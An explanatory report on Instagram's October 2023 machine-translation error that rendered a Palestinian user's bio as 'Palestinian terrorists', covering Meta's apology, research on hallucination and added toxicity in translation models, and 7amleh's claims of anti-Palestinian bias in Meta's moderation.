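# Instagram's "Palestinian terrorists" translation error of October 2023 and 7amleh's response

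## What Instagram's translation did and how Meta responded

In mid-October 2023, about a week into the war between Israel and Hamas, Instagram's automatic translation rendered a line of profile text as "Praise be to god, Palestinian terrorists are fighting for their freedom". The line contained the English word "Palestinian", the Palestinian flag emoji and the Arabic phrase *alhamdulillah*, which means "praise be to God" and is used about as casually as "thank God" in English. It contained nothing about terrorism, fighting or freedom. Meta, which owns Instagram, fixed the error and apologised, but did not publicly explain the cause.

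The line appeared in an Instagram bio, the short text users write about themselves at the top of their profile. When a bio contains a foreign language, Instagram can offer the viewer a "see translation" button, which brings up a machine translation. A neural network produces the translation using patterns it learned from large collections of text, its training data. The button does not alter the bio itself, and only viewers who pressed it saw the word "terrorist", so headlines about Instagram "adding" the word to people's bios are slightly inaccurate. But a viewer who knew no Arabic could easily have taken the translated sentence for the user's own words.

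Meta also owns Facebook and WhatsApp, and Palestinians had complained for years about its content moderation, meaning its decisions to remove, hide or restrict what users post. The non-profit organisation 7amleh, the Arab Center for the Advancement of Social Media, collects such complaints and works for Palestinian digital rights (the 7 stands for an Arabic "h"). GlobalGiving's fundraising profile, *7amleh- Arab Center for Social Media Advancement*, lists 2013 as its founding year and Jerusalem, Gaza, the West Bank and Israel as its team's locations. Novara Media's *Meta Systematically Suppresses Palestinian Voices, Research Finds* names Nadim Nashif as founder and executive director. According to 7amleh's *About Us*, the group does research and monitoring, trains activists in digital security and campaigning, and lobbies governments and companies. The group also discloses on that page, as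 Israeli law requires, that most of its funding comes from "foreign governmental entities".

7amleh is an advocate, but it gathers its own evidence. In 2021, during protests over evictions in the Sheikh Jarrah neighbourhood of East Jerusalem and Israeli air strikes on Gaza, it put up a form where people could report posts they thought a platform had wrongly restricted. It received about five hundred submissions in roughly two weeks, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Dozens of organisations then signed a letter asking Meta for more openness, and Meta commissioned an independent audit. 7amleh now collects reported cases through 7or, its Palestinian Observatory of Digital Rights Violations.

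### Khan Man's test

Most of what the public knows about the error comes from one man's experiment. Khan Man, a TikTok user who posts as ytkingkhan and is not Palestinian, heard about it from a Palestinian friend. Al-Sibai reports in *Instagram Apologizes for Bug that Added "Terrorist" to Palestinian User Bios*, written for the technology site Futurism, that Khan Man withheld the friend's name because he did not want anyone to "dox" her, or expose her identity online. He put the combination of word, flag and phrase into his own bio, pressed the button and recorded his screen.

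404 Media, a technology news site, published the exact text he used and what Instagram made of it.

| Text in the bio | English that "see translation" produced |
|---|---|
| "Palestinian", the flag emoji and the Arabic phrase | "Praise be to god, Palestinian terrorists are fighting for their freedom" |
| The same text, on a later try | "Palestinian terrorists [Palestinian flag] Praise be to Allah" |
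| The Arabic phrase alone | "Thank God" |

The input included the word "Palestinian" in English, and Instagram translated the Arabic, a religious phrase, correctly in all three results. Some summaries omit or blur the fact that "Palestinian" was already in English. Tech Policy Press, for instance, wrote that Instagram had translated "the Arabic text" as "Palestinian terrorists", which would mean that the software had read the religious phrase as a reference to terrorism. The Guardian's *Instagram apologises for adding ‘terrorist’ to some Palestinian user profiles* (Taylor, 2023) gets this detail right.

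In *'Meta definitely needs to address this'*, a report for the Daily Dot, Ettinger quotes Khan Man explaining that the praise of God was the only part not in English and that Instagram translated it fine, but then "they just inserted the t word in there". That describes the second result well. The first is stranger because it includes an invented clause about a fight for freedom and omits the flag.

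Trying the Arabic alone was a sensible control, but Khan Man removed the word "Palestinian" and the flag together. The results show that the error came from combining the Arabic with what he removed, but not whether the word, the flag or both triggered it. The reports also do not describe a test with another nationality and flag in the same place.

For a few days, it was also unclear whether the error had happened at all. Ettinger reported that the Daily Dot could not reproduce it and had seen no other accounts with it, and that Meta had not answered questions about whether the claim was genuine. The failure to reproduce the error is weak evidence against Khan Man, because he had already posted a second video saying it was gone. Still, the only evidence available outside the company was a screen recording from one small account. Meta's apology confirmed that the error was real but did not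 show how common it had been.

### From the first video to the apology

The sources disagree by a day about when the story starts. Otherwise the order of events is fairly clear:

- Sunday 15 or Monday 16 October 2023: Khan Man posts his first video. The BBC's *Instagram sorry for adding 'terrorist' to some Palestinian user bios* says that he posted on X and TikTok on Sunday, while Ettinger dates the video to Monday. By the time of this video Instagram was already giving the shorter of the two faulty translations, which he took for a botched repair.
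- Later the same day: he posts a follow-up. The bio now comes out as "Palestinian" and "thank God", with no terrorists in it. He says that Instagram fixed it "almost immediately" after his first video.
- Thursday 19 October: 404 Media publishes its report, with an apology from Meta.
- Friday 20 October: the story is international news. Dawn's *Instagram apologises for adding ‘terrorist’ label to some Palestinian user profiles* (2023), in Pakistan, relays the BBC's report that evening.
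- About 25 October: 404 Media returns to the subject and notes that after six days Meta has still not explained what happened.
- 14 December: US Senator Elizabeth Warren writes to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about reports that the company was suppressing Palestinian content. Warren cites both faulty translations in the letter.

On this chronology, Meta fixed the translation three or four days before it apologised. The only publicity at the time of the fix was a handful of social media posts, and Meta apologised once reporters had the evidence. Gizmodo's *Instagram Apologizes for Putting ‘Terrorist’ In Palestinian Users’ Bios* dates the fix only to "last week".

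Khan Man estimated that the fault lasted "at least three hours", based on the timestamps on his Instagram story, according to Al-Sibai. That estimate covers only the time he was watching. His friend had run into the error before he did, so it must have begun earlier, but nobody outside Meta knows how much earlier.

Even less is known about how many people were affected, because Meta never published a number. Al-Sibai wrote of "at least two users", Khan Man and his friend, and the public evidence shows no others. The real number may well be higher, though this is only an inference. The combination is a natural thing for a Palestinian Muslim to put in a profile, and people have little reason to press "see translation" on their own bio, so the owner of an affected profile could easily have missed the error.

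### What Meta said

Meta gave several outlets much the same two-sentence apology. A spokesperson told 404 Media that the company had "fixed a problem that briefly caused inappropriate Arabic translations" in "some of our products", and added, "We sincerely apologize that this happened."

Meta's response had some merit. It came quickly once 404 Media had sent its evidence, did not dispute the facts, and did not hint that the user had provoked the result. The translation had been correct for days by then, and companies often say no more than this when the press asks about a bug they have already fixed.

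Meta's statement still gives very little detail. It doesn't include the words "Palestinian" or "terrorist", and a reader who hadn't seen the news story could not have guessed what the mistake was. "Inappropriate Arabic translations" is also an odd description, because the Arabic was the part the software got right. Meta did not say when the problem began or how many profiles it affected, and "briefly" could mean three hours or several days. The phrase "some of our products" implies that the fault reached beyond Instagram bios, but Meta named no other product, and the news reports mention no case from one.

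More importantly, Meta did not say which translation system had produced the sentence, why it had done so, or how the company had fixed the problem. Engineers might have corrected whatever in the system linked the two words, or they might have only blocked one bad output for one combination of words. Khan Man's bio would have looked the same to him either way, but after the second kind of repair, a slightly different bio could still bring the word back.

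404 Media's follow-up story, *Instagram Is Hiding Its 'Palestinian Terrorists' Translation Problem Inside a Black Box*, observed that the silence had left people to make up their own theories, including a disgruntled employee and state interference. The article offers no evidence for either theory, and Meta's two-sentence response did not rule them out.

### First reactions

When users noticed the error, Israel was bombing Gaza after Hamas's attack on 7 October, and people who posted in support of Palestinians were already complaining that Instagram hid their posts. Many of them complained of shadow banning, which means reducing the reach of a user's posts without telling the user. The Pakistani writer Fatima Bhutto was among them. Her followers told her that they could not find her Stories, which are posts that vanish after 24 hours. On Sunday 15 October Andy Stone, Meta's communications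 director, acknowledged a bug that cut the reach of some Stories. According to the BBC, Stone said that it had affected accounts equally around the world and "had nothing to do with the subject matter". Three days later, in a blog post that Gizmodo quotes, Meta denied that it was "deliberately suppressing voice".

Meta was also under pressure to restrict more content. On 19 October, the day of the first 404 Media report, the European Commission sent Meta and TikTok formal requests for information about how they were limiting disinformation and illegal content after the Hamas attacks. Meta's own software had written the offending words in the translation, so the error was not strictly part of the dispute over which posts Meta should remove or leave up. But it was the second fault in a week that Meta had to explain to much the same users, and they saw the two as related.

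Al-Sibai relays the Guardian's interview with an anonymous former Facebook employee who still had access to discussions among Meta's staff. The former employee said that the translation error and the complaints of suppression had "really pushed a lot of people over the edge" inside the company. "You cannot keep blaming it on glitches", this person said, when the result dehumanised Palestinians and fed the idea that all of them are terrorists. This is one unnamed person's reading of how former colleagues felt, so it cannot show how widespread the anger was, and the former employee does not claim to know what caused the error. The account does suggest that some Meta staff were no more satisfied with the word "glitch" than users were.

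The other comment came from Ali, who is Palestinian and represents the digital rights organisation Electronic Frontiers Australia. He wanted Meta to make clear whether the error stemmed from the degree of automation, a problem with the training data, or "the human factor in these tools". He called the evidence that Palestinians were losing accounts anecdotal, but added that Meta often attributed such cases to its automated moderation and that Palestinians seemed increasingly to be the ones affected.

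Meta never answered Ali's questions in public. It described the error as a brief problem with some translations, said it had fixed it, and apologised. Gabriel Nicholas and Aliya Bhatia, researchers at the Center for Democracy and Technology who spoke to 404 Media, suspected that the software had learned to associate Palestinians with terrorism from its training data. 7amleh's *Digital Suppression During War* (2023) treats the error as one more case of Meta's AI dehumanising Palestinians on platforms that were already silencing them.

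## How a translation system could add the word "terrorist"

A neural translation model writes its output one piece at a time. It first splits the source text into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or symbols such as an emoji. The model's encoder turns each token into a list of numbers that also reflects the tokens around it. Its decoder then uses the source text and the words it has already written to give every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The model adds a token, calculates new probabilities, and repeats this until it produces a marker for the end of the text.

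The probability of a whole translation, with words w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, is therefore a product:

P(translation | source) = P(w₁ | source) × P(w₂ | w₁, source) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂, source) × …

Many systems use beam search, which builds a few candidate translations in parallel and chooses the one whose word probabilities have the highest product.

A translation model chooses each word based partly on the source text and partly on the words it has already written. In *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022) estimated the share of each influence in a Meta model and found that the source's share averaged only 39%. Continuing its own text in a likely way makes the model's output fluent, and the source text normally keeps that output close to the original meaning.

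### Why a short bio constrains the output so weakly

Khan Man's bio had the English adjective "Palestinian", a flag emoji and an Arabic religious phrase, with no verb and no statement about anybody. Translation models learn mostly from pairs of matching sentences, and the bio looked very little like those. It was also unusual because "Palestinian" was already in English, the target language, so the software only needed to copy it. Once the decoder had written "Praise be to god, Palestinian", the source text gave little indication of whether a flag, a noun or nothing should come next.

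A toy example shows how a pattern in the training data can then determine the translation. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a next word is proportional to how often that word follows the earlier words, multiplied by how well the source fits a translation that continues with that word. A real network does not calculate the two factors separately. The numbers below are invented, and the example considers only three candidates.

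| Candidate after "Palestinian" | Habit | Fit with a full sentence about doctors | Resulting share | Fit with the bio | Resulting share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "doctors" | 0.01 | 0.50 | 98.6% | 0.10 | 9% |
| "terrorists" | 0.06 | 0.001 | 1.2% | 0.10 | 55% |
| flag emoji | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.40 | 36% |

When the model translates a full Arabic sentence about Palestinian doctors, the source text outweighs the word frequencies in the training data, and the model writes "doctors". When it translates the bio, the flag fits the source four times as well as "terrorists" does, but "terrorists" is six times as common after "Palestinian" in this imaginary training data, so the model writes "terrorists".

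This mistake makes further mistakes more likely. Once the system has written "terrorists", a plural noun, the English sentence needs a verb next. A clause such as "are fighting for their freedom" becomes a likely continuation even though nothing in the bio corresponds to it. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for output that the source text doesn't support.

### Nicholas and Bhatia's account

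The toy example assumes that "terrorists" often follows "Palestinian" in the training data. *Lost in Translation* (2023), a paper on language models that Gabriel Nicholas and Aliya Bhatia published a few months before the error, gives reasons to believe something like this. It explains that a language model learns which words appear near one another but does not learn what they mean. Developers take much of the training text from the internet, so the model also picks up the prejudices of the people who wrote it. The paper's most relevant example is an experiment in which the language model GPT-3 completed the phrase "Two Muslims walked into a". Violent language appeared in 66% of the completions, three times the figure for other religious groups.

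Models that handle many languages at once are still trained mostly on English text, because there is so much more of it. They form links between languages, which helps with languages that have little text, but the same links carry English associations into languages where they do not belong. For instance, a model might connect the word for "dove" with peace in every language, although the Basque word can be an insult.

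Applied to Instagram, the argument is that English speakers have spent years writing about Palestinians and Arabs as terrorists, and that the software reproduced this pattern when "Palestinian" appeared beside Arabic script. Nicholas told 404 Media that a model is "not going to pull that association out of thin air", especially when no word in the source text relates to it. This is the best argument for the account, because hallucination explains why a model might add an unsupported word but not why the word was "terrorist", and the training data is the obvious source.

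A model can also learn an association without a huge number of examples. *Lost in Translation* describes how a Google model for detecting abusive comments flagged the Italian word *sfiga*, roughly "bad luck", as hate speech. Only three examples in its training set contained that string of letters, and two were labeled hate speech because they used a related insult.

The paper also gives an earlier example from translation. Hungarian pronouns do not mark gender, and around 2020 Google Translate chose English pronouns for Hungarian sentences based on stereotypes in its training data. The comparison is limited, because an English sentence often needs a "he" or a "she", while nothing about the bio required a noun after "Palestinian".

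The argument about scarce training data looks weaker. Bhatia told 404 Media that Meta is short of training data in Arabic dialects, which leaves a model dependent on whatever examples exist. But *Lost in Translation* classes Arabic as a high-resource language, one of only seven including English, and the phrase in the bio is standard Arabic that Instagram translated correctly. A shortage of dialect text may well cause other errors, but the explanation for this one has to rest almost entirely on the English association.

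Nicholas and Bhatia stressed to 404 Media that outsiders cannot be certain what happened, because Meta discloses so little about how it uses these models. Nicholas also left open whether the error was a one-off or a sign of systematic bias, and if it was bias, whether it came from the English data, the Arabic data or somewhere else. He said the best remedy would depend on the answer.

### What the trials can tell apart

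Khan Man's trials are consistent with a learned association, since "terrorists" appeared only when both "Palestinian" and the flag were present. But he never tested the word and the flag separately or tried another nationality, so the results could reflect several different associations.

If "Afghan", the Afghan flag and the same Arabic phrase had also produced "terrorists", the model would seem to have linked terrorism with a nationality next to a Muslim expression, rather than with Palestinians in particular. If "Norwegian" had produced it too, the whole explanation would be doubtful. Testing "Palestinian" and the Palestinian flag with an Arabic "good morning" would have shown whether the religious phrase mattered. Meta's repair ended the chance to run these tests on the faulty version.

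The longer translation offers a small extra clue because it joins a hostile label to a sympathetic clause about fighting for freedom. People who argue about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict use both kinds of language, often in the same article, so a model trained on such arguments could plausibly combine them.

Alternatively, the error may have been an isolated fault, with the bio being an unusual input that happened to produce an offensive translation. Some evidence supports this explanation. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues, 2023) found that tiny changes to a source sentence, such as a misspelling, a wrong capital or a common word added at the start, could turn an adequate translation into a very bad one. How well a model translated the original sentence barely predicted whether the change would cause such a failure.

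An isolated fault would explain why the software failed, but not why it produced the word "terrorist" about Palestinians. A learned association could explain the word, and the two explanations are compatible. On the most natural reading, a weak input let the model drift from the source towards a phrase it had learned. How general the problem was remains in dispute. An association that would appear whenever the input was weak is much more serious than a fault that affected one string.

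The rumour of deliberate tampering is less plausible. The trials do not rule it out, since an insider could presumably have planted a bad translation. But a crude substitution would probably replace the same word in the same way each time, and Instagram's two faulty translations differed. The difference suggests that something in Meta's system had changed, since beam search on an unchanged model normally gives the same output for the same input. A partial repair would explain the difference, as Khan Man supposed, but so would a system that picks some of its words at random. An ordinary translation model can produce such a sentence without tampering.

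### The cause Meta reportedly found

Meta's apology did not explain the error, but an internal explanation reached the press within days. *Inside Meta, Debate Over What’s Fair in Suppressing Comments in the Palestinian Territories*, by Purnell, Schechner and Horwitz, appeared in the Wall Street Journal on 21 October 2023 and drew on internal Meta documents. It first calls the error a "glitch". According to a later passage, which The Verge appears to reproduce word for word in *Meta’s moderators can’t agree on how to deal with harmful content* (2023), Meta had declared a "site event", an urgent problem that needs immediate repair, because its systems were mistranslating "certain innocuous Arabic language references to Palestinians". One of these had become "Palestinian terrorists". An investigation attributed the problem to "hallucinations by a machine learning system".

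The passage cites an internal document for the site event but doesn't attribute the finding to a named speaker. Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, a summary of the Journal's report, explains the error more loosely, as the result of an AI that "tries to elaborate on any given subject". This seems to be a paraphrase of "hallucinations", not a separate explanation from Meta. Ynetnews also describes "Palestinian" as an Arabic word in the source text, but it was in English in Khan Man's bio.

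The Journal's version is the best available evidence of the cause, although it is second-hand. It is strong evidence against tampering, unless Meta's investigators were mistaken. It also weakens the narrowest isolated-fault account, in which only one phrase was mistranslated, because it describes errors in "certain references" and gives the terrorist translation as one example. The passage does not list the other phrases or show whether their translations were also offensive.

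The internal finding doesn't explain why the system added the word "terrorist". "Hallucination" describes a kind of output, and engineers could apply the label without looking for the association in the training data. So the finding is consistent with Nicholas and Bhatia's account but doesn't confirm it.

Meta has been more forthcoming about other mistakes. In July 2024 its systems wrongly put a fact-check label on a photograph of Donald Trump after the attempt to assassinate him, and its chatbot, Meta AI, gave poor answers about the shooting. *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses* (Kaplan, 2024), a post by Meta's vice president for global policy, addressed both errors within about a week. Kaplan attributed the chatbot's answers to a known weakness of such systems with breaking news and denied that either error came from bias. The post gives little technical detail, but it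 is an explanation from a named executive, and the Palestinian users whose bios Instagram mistranslated got nothing comparable.

Meta did not confirm which model had translated the bios. The two well-publicised candidates were Meta's NLLB-200 (No Language Left Behind), released in 2022 to cover 200 languages, and SeamlessM4T, which handles both speech and text and came out in August 2023, two months before the error. Martin wrote in *Instagram Egregiously Mistranslates Palestinian User Bios, Inserting Word “Terrorist”*, a report for the trade magazine MultiLingual, that it was unclear whether SeamlessM4T was involved. Bhatia suggested that companies disclose which models they use, which languages are in the training data and where that data comes from.

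### How often translation models do this

Before October 2023, Meta's researchers were already measuring this type of error, which they call added toxicity. The term means abusive or harmful wording that appears in a translation but not in its source. *No Language Left Behind* (2022) reports possible added toxicity in an average of 0.27% of translations into English and 0.80% of translations out of English. The researchers could not tell how much of the difference came from real errors and how much from word lists that flagged harmless terms.

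Costa-jussà and colleagues then ran a harder test, using an NLLB model to translate 472,991 English sentences, built from templates such as "I am a disabled parent", into 164 languages. None of the English sentences contained an item from the toxicity lists, but between 0% and 5% of the translations did, depending on the language. The rate was below 1% for all but 13 languages. Rates were highest for made-up descriptors (3.0%) and terms about sexual orientation (1.5%).

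They also looked for the cause. Sometimes the model mistranslated a harmless word as an offensive one, and sometimes it added an offensive word that corresponded to nothing in the source. Offensive wording was about twice as common (0.60% against 0.30%) when the source had little influence on the output and the translation of a descriptor kept changing with the noun beside it. This supports the general explanation that a model is more likely to add something harmful when its output depends only weakly on the source.

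Guerreiro and colleagues found stronger evidence that such wording can come straight from training data. They examined over 100 translation directions using M2M-100, a family of conventional translation models. More than one in eight hallucinations in Tamil contained toxic text. The same toxic phrases appeared in translations of quite different source sentences, and in the output of several models. The researchers also searched the web text behind the training set and found reference translations that matched the toxic hallucinations exactly. Instagram's sentence about terrorists fighting for their freedom could have a similar origin, though only someone with Meta's training data could check.

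Other results in the same study make the Instagram error look surprising, because they imply that Arabic into English should have been one of the safer directions. The largest M2M model hallucinated in about 11% of translations between English and languages with little training data, but in only 0.034% for the middle group and in none for the languages with the most data. The medium-sized model's hallucination rate was 2.3% into English and 4.1% out of it, and toxic hallucinations appeared mainly in translations out of English. For languages with a moderate or large amount of training data, nearly all the hallucinations into English were repeated words rather than fluent inventions.

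The likely explanation is that these figures describe a different kind of text. The M2M results come from full Wikipedia sentences, which are very different from a profile bio with two scripts and an emoji. Costa-jussà and colleagues warn that their template sentences, which imitate conversation, cannot measure added toxicity in biographical information. They also tested only translation out of English. A low rate on either test would have given Meta little assurance about bios.

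The tests also count only the words on their lists, which cover profanities, common insults, pornographic terms, hate speech and similar language. "Terrorist" is common in news reports, so a list that included it would flag many accurate translations. *SeamlessM4T* (2023) used the same kind of list and counted a case only when the output scored as more toxic than the input. If "terrorist" was not on the English list, the test would not have flagged Instagram's sentence.

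Meta has since worked on catching such additions before users see them. *Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation* (Costa-jussà, Dale and colleagues, November 2023) described MinTox, a filter that works during translation. It removed roughly 25% to 95% of the added toxicity in SeamlessM4T's output, depending on the subject matter and whether the task involved speech or text. Meta's *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a project covering 1,600 languages, introduces a classifier called OmniTOX as an alternative to word lists. Trained on examples in only English and Spanish, it averaged 0.82 across 30 languages on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, which makes it useful but far from reliable, particularly for an insult that depends on whom the sentence describes.

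Hallucination remains uncommon in translation, and *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) still describes it as well known but "atypical". Its form has changed, however, as companies have turned to large language models for translation. In *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, Vasileva and Sim (2026) report on work at the translation company Language Weaver. They found that older systems tended to fail with obvious babble, while newer ones may add a word or two that fits the context. In one case, an English sentence mentioned "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" without naming a country, and the Dutch translation attributed the program to North Korea. This error closely resembles the shorter of Instagram's two faulty translations, which was correct except for one added word.

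Such additions are hard to catch automatically. Vasileva and Sim tested two methods on 197 English-to-Italian translations, 22 of which contained small additions. A model that scores translation quality caught only 18% of these. A second method, which looks for stretches of the output that match nothing in the source, caught 77% but also raised 59 false alarms, some of them for translations that had rightly spelled something out. The five additions it missed were all single words, because the researchers had set it to ignore anything shorter than two words. A lower limit produced too many false alarms. With that setting, the method would also have missed "terrorists" added on its own.

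## 7amleh's case that the error was part of a pattern, and Meta's reply

Nicholas and Bhatia left open whether the translation error was a one-off, but 7amleh argued from November 2023 that it was part of Meta's long record of restricting Palestinian posts, and blamed biased training data.

7amleh first made the argument in a fairly modest form, in a briefing of 1 November. The briefing lists the "Palestinian terrorist" translation as one of ten observations about Meta, alongside users being unable to comment and Instagram hiding Palestinian flags. 7amleh complains that Meta claimed to have fixed the bug "without providing an explanation". It adds that Meta used the word "hallucinations" when it apologised but ignored possible bias in the training data. The apology Meta gave reporters does not contain that word. It comes from the Wall Street Journal's account of Meta's internal investigation,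 which 7amleh seems to have confused with the apology. The complaint about training data still holds, because neither the apology nor the reported finding dealt with it.

### "AI-driven dehumanization"

A stronger version of this argument followed on 7 November, when Palestinian human rights and civil society organisations issued a joint statement, *Palestinian Digital Rights Coalition Calls on Meta to Stop Dehumanizing Palestinians* (2023), which 7amleh published. The coalition cited the translation alongside WhatsApp's AI sticker generator, which had produced pictures of children holding guns for the prompt "Palestinian". It concluded that Meta had a "pervasive problem of AI-driven dehumanization", which it blamed on biased training data. 7amleh's October report, *Digital Suppression During War*, contains the same passage almost word for word.

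7amleh's argument is roughly that, within a few weeks, two Meta products linked Palestinians with violence without being prompted to. Both products were trained on large datasets, and Palestinians had for years accused Meta of silencing them. On this view, it would be odd to treat each new case as a separate accident.

Two errors in the same direction are more suggestive than one, but the coalition states the cause as fact, and neither text analyzes Meta's training data. 7amleh could hardly have done so, since Meta had not said which model produced the translation or what it was trained on.

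Meeting the coalition's demands would have at least partly filled that gap. The coalition wanted an "immediate and comprehensive audit" of all the datasets Meta used to train AI for content moderation. Read literally, that demand leaves out translation, but a second one covers it by calling for an inquiry into "the recent events related to Meta's AI models" and full disclosure of where the datasets came from and what they contained.

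In February 2024, 7amleh published a position paper by the writer and artist Ameera Kawash, *Impacts of AI Technologies on Palestinian Lives and Narratives*. Kawash (2024) explains more carefully than the coalition did how a model picks up prejudices from web data, which developers often collect without consent. Kawash asks companies to give access to the datasets behind popular AI tools, record where the data came from, and include Palestine in their tests for safety and bias. The last request is the most practical, because a company could do it without publishing anything. The paper surveys existing reports and includes no tests of its own. It cites the WhatsApp stickers but does not discuss the Instagram translation, so it adds no evidence about that error.

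Mona Shtaya, a digital rights campaigner, blamed neglect more than biased data. In *How Meta's platforms normalize anti-Palestinian racism*, Shtaya (2023) attributed the "particularly egregious" translation to Meta's limited understanding of local politics and its failure to invest in better moderation. She wrote that technology companies demean Palestinian views "deliberately or not", and argued that Meta's apologies could not repair the damage when such failures kept recurring. At the time she worked for the campaign group Digital Action and had non-resident posts at two Washington think tanks, the Tahrir Institute for Middle East Policy and the Middle East Institute. Another Middle East Institute article, which spells her name Shtayyeh, places her at 7amleh, so she is better seen as an ally of the group than as an independent observer.

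### The review Meta paid for

The claim of a pattern rests mostly on content moderation, where there is much more evidence. The evidence most awkward for Meta is an audit it commissioned after the protests of May 2021 from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR). The audit, published in September 2022, concluded that Meta's actions "appear to have had an adverse human rights impact" on Palestinians' freedom of expression and assembly, political participation and freedom from discrimination. According to a later letter to Meta from two US senators, which summarized the audit, Meta had also wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2024).

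BSR described the bias as unintentional, and one of its examples shows how a policy could produce it without hostile engineers or a biased model. Meta bans praise of "dangerous organisations" and relies heavily on US terrorism lists to define them. Hamas is on those lists, but it also governed Gaza. Palestinians talking about their own politics were therefore more likely than Israelis to break the rule, and the penalties for breaking it were unusually severe.

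The review covers one episode and concerns moderation, but it meant Meta could not claim ignorance by October 2023. Meta had promised changes, including better detection of hostile speech in Hebrew. Shtaya reports that Meta told its Oversight Board in September 2023 that it had achieved this. According to internal documents described in the Wall Street Journal, Meta was not using its Hebrew filter on Instagram comments in October because the filter had too little data to work properly.

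### The lowered threshold

7amleh gives particular weight to Meta's decision after 7 October to lower the confidence threshold for hiding hostile comments on Instagram. Meta's filters score each comment for how likely it is to break the rules, and the threshold is the score at which they act. It was normally 80%. Meta cut it to 40% for Israel, Lebanon, Syria, Egypt and the Palestinian territories, and then to 25% for the Palestinian territories alone.

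If the scores were accurate, one in five comments scoring exactly 80% would be harmless, compared with three in four of those scoring exactly 25%. How many harmless comments Instagram hid depends on how the scores were distributed and how accurate they were, and Meta does not publish error rates.

7amleh describes the change differently from the Journal. Its October report says Meta's systems now needed only 25% confidence "before taking down Arabic/Palestinian content". The senators' letter, which cites the Journal, describes hiding comments by users in the Palestinian territories. Hiding a comment is milder than deleting a post, and a rule based on where a comment comes from differs from a rule about Arabic. 7amleh also leaves out the 40% stage, which applied to Israel too.

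Part of the confusion may be because Meta lowered more than one threshold that month. Meta told the Oversight Board, which it set up to review its moderation decisions, about a change to its filter for graphic and violent content. That change did remove posts, but it applied to Israel as well as Gaza and to every language. On 13 October, Meta also announced a lower threshold for keeping borderline posts out of its recommendations.

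| What the filter did | Where the lower threshold applied | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Hid hostile Instagram comments | Israel, Lebanon, Syria, Egypt and the Palestinian territories | 80% to 40% |
| Hid hostile Instagram comments | Palestinian territories only | 40% to 25% |
| Removed graphic and violent content | Israel and Gaza, in all languages | Figures not public |
| Kept borderline posts out of recommendations | Instagram and Facebook | Figures not public |

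Hateful comments surged after the attack and kept coming after the first cut, especially from the Palestinian territories, according to a Meta manager cited in *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments*. Meta made the second cut in response. It also told the Oversight Board that it had put safety first when it changed the graphic content filter. These are serious reasons in the week after a massacre, and the first cut treated Israelis and Palestinians alike. But Meta applied the strictest setting to Palestinians while its filter for hostile Hebrew comments was switched off. As a result, Palestinians were more likely to have harmless comments hidden and to see abuse against them stay up.

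### Counting the complaints

Human Rights Watch collected the largest outside set of cases from those weeks for *Meta's Broken Promises* (December 2023). It asked on social media, in English, Arabic and Hebrew, for evidence of online censorship of any view about Israel and Palestine. Researchers reviewed the 1,285 reports that arrived by 28 November and excluded those with too little evidence or with speech that might count as incitement, which left 1,050. In 1,049 of these, Meta had restricted peaceful support for Palestinians, and the other case involved support for Israel.

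Human Rights Watch states that this ratio "does not necessarily reflect the overall distribution of censorship", and people with a grievance about Palestinian content may have been much more likely to see its request for cases and respond. The individual cases are more convincing than the total. Instagram and Facebook repeatedly removed comments such as "Ceasefire Now" as spam. Instagram also cited its nudity rules to take down a picture of a dead father in Gaza holding his dead daughter, both fully clothed. In over 300 cases users could not appeal, often because the appeal button did not work.

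Meta replied to Human Rights Watch that its temporary measures could result in "inadvertently limiting harmless or even helpful content", and that it could not always review everything during a conflict. So it accepted that it had made such mistakes, but not that they showed bias. Human Rights Watch acknowledged that Meta left up much pro-Palestinian speech and criticism of Israel.

7amleh's own numbers come from 7or, whose October report counts 879 violations on Meta's platforms in the first month of the war. Only 336 of these were cases of censorship. The other 543 were cases of hate speech, incitement and harassment, mostly complaints that Meta had failed to remove content. The number of reports also depends on events. 7amleh received over 1,400 after 7 October, compared with 1,100 in all of 2022, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Meta may have restricted more posts in those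 weeks, but people were also posting more about the war and were more alert to restrictions.

In June 2026, 7amleh published a study of a much longer run of 7or data. *The Platformicide of Palestine 2021–2025* (Cristiano, 2026) analysed 3,520 cases that users had submitted over five years, split almost evenly between Facebook and Instagram. 7amleh collected the data, and Fabio Cristiano, who teaches conflict studies at Utrecht University, led the study. He could identify the rule that a user had supposedly broken in only 1,144 cases. Of those, 654 (57%) involved the ban on dangerous organisations, which fits BSR's finding about the same policy. Meta did not respond to almost half of the 2,828 appeals that 7amleh submitted.

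The study's best evidence is Meta's reversals, because they don't rest only on users' opinions. After 7amleh raised cases with the company, Meta reversed its decision in 926 of them, about 26% of the total, usually without giving a clear reason. The study also reports that restorations rose from 17 before 7 October 2023 to 330 after it. The rise is hard to interpret, because these figures add up to 347, far short of 926, and the percentages printed beside them imply a smaller set of cases.

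Cristiano defines "platformicide" as the "structural and intentional erasure" of Palestinians' presence on social media. The study's data can't establish that the erasure is intentional. The cases are not a random sample of Meta's decisions, according to a footnote in the study, and there is no comparison group of Israeli or other users. Only 620 submissions, under 18%, came with a screenshot showing both the penalty and the content that triggered it. The study makes a good case that Meta enforces its rules opaquely and often wrongly against Palestinians, but someone at Meta would have to supply evidence that it does so on purpose.

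Novara Media asked Meta for comment on the study and published its article on 13 August 2026 without a reply.

### From moderation to translation

Even if 7amleh is right about moderation, the translation error may have had a different cause. Moderation filters score posts and hide or remove some of them, while translation models generate new text. The two systems might have shared some training data or components, but no public evidence shows that they did.

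The lowered threshold is a poor example of AI bias, although 7amleh puts both it and the translation error under bias. Managers chose the number 25, so Instagram would have hidden more harmless Palestinian comments than before even if the filter had learned from perfectly balanced data. An audit of datasets would have found nothing wrong. The word "terrorists" in the translation probably came from an association in the training data. No manager chose it, so a change of policy would not have fixed the error.

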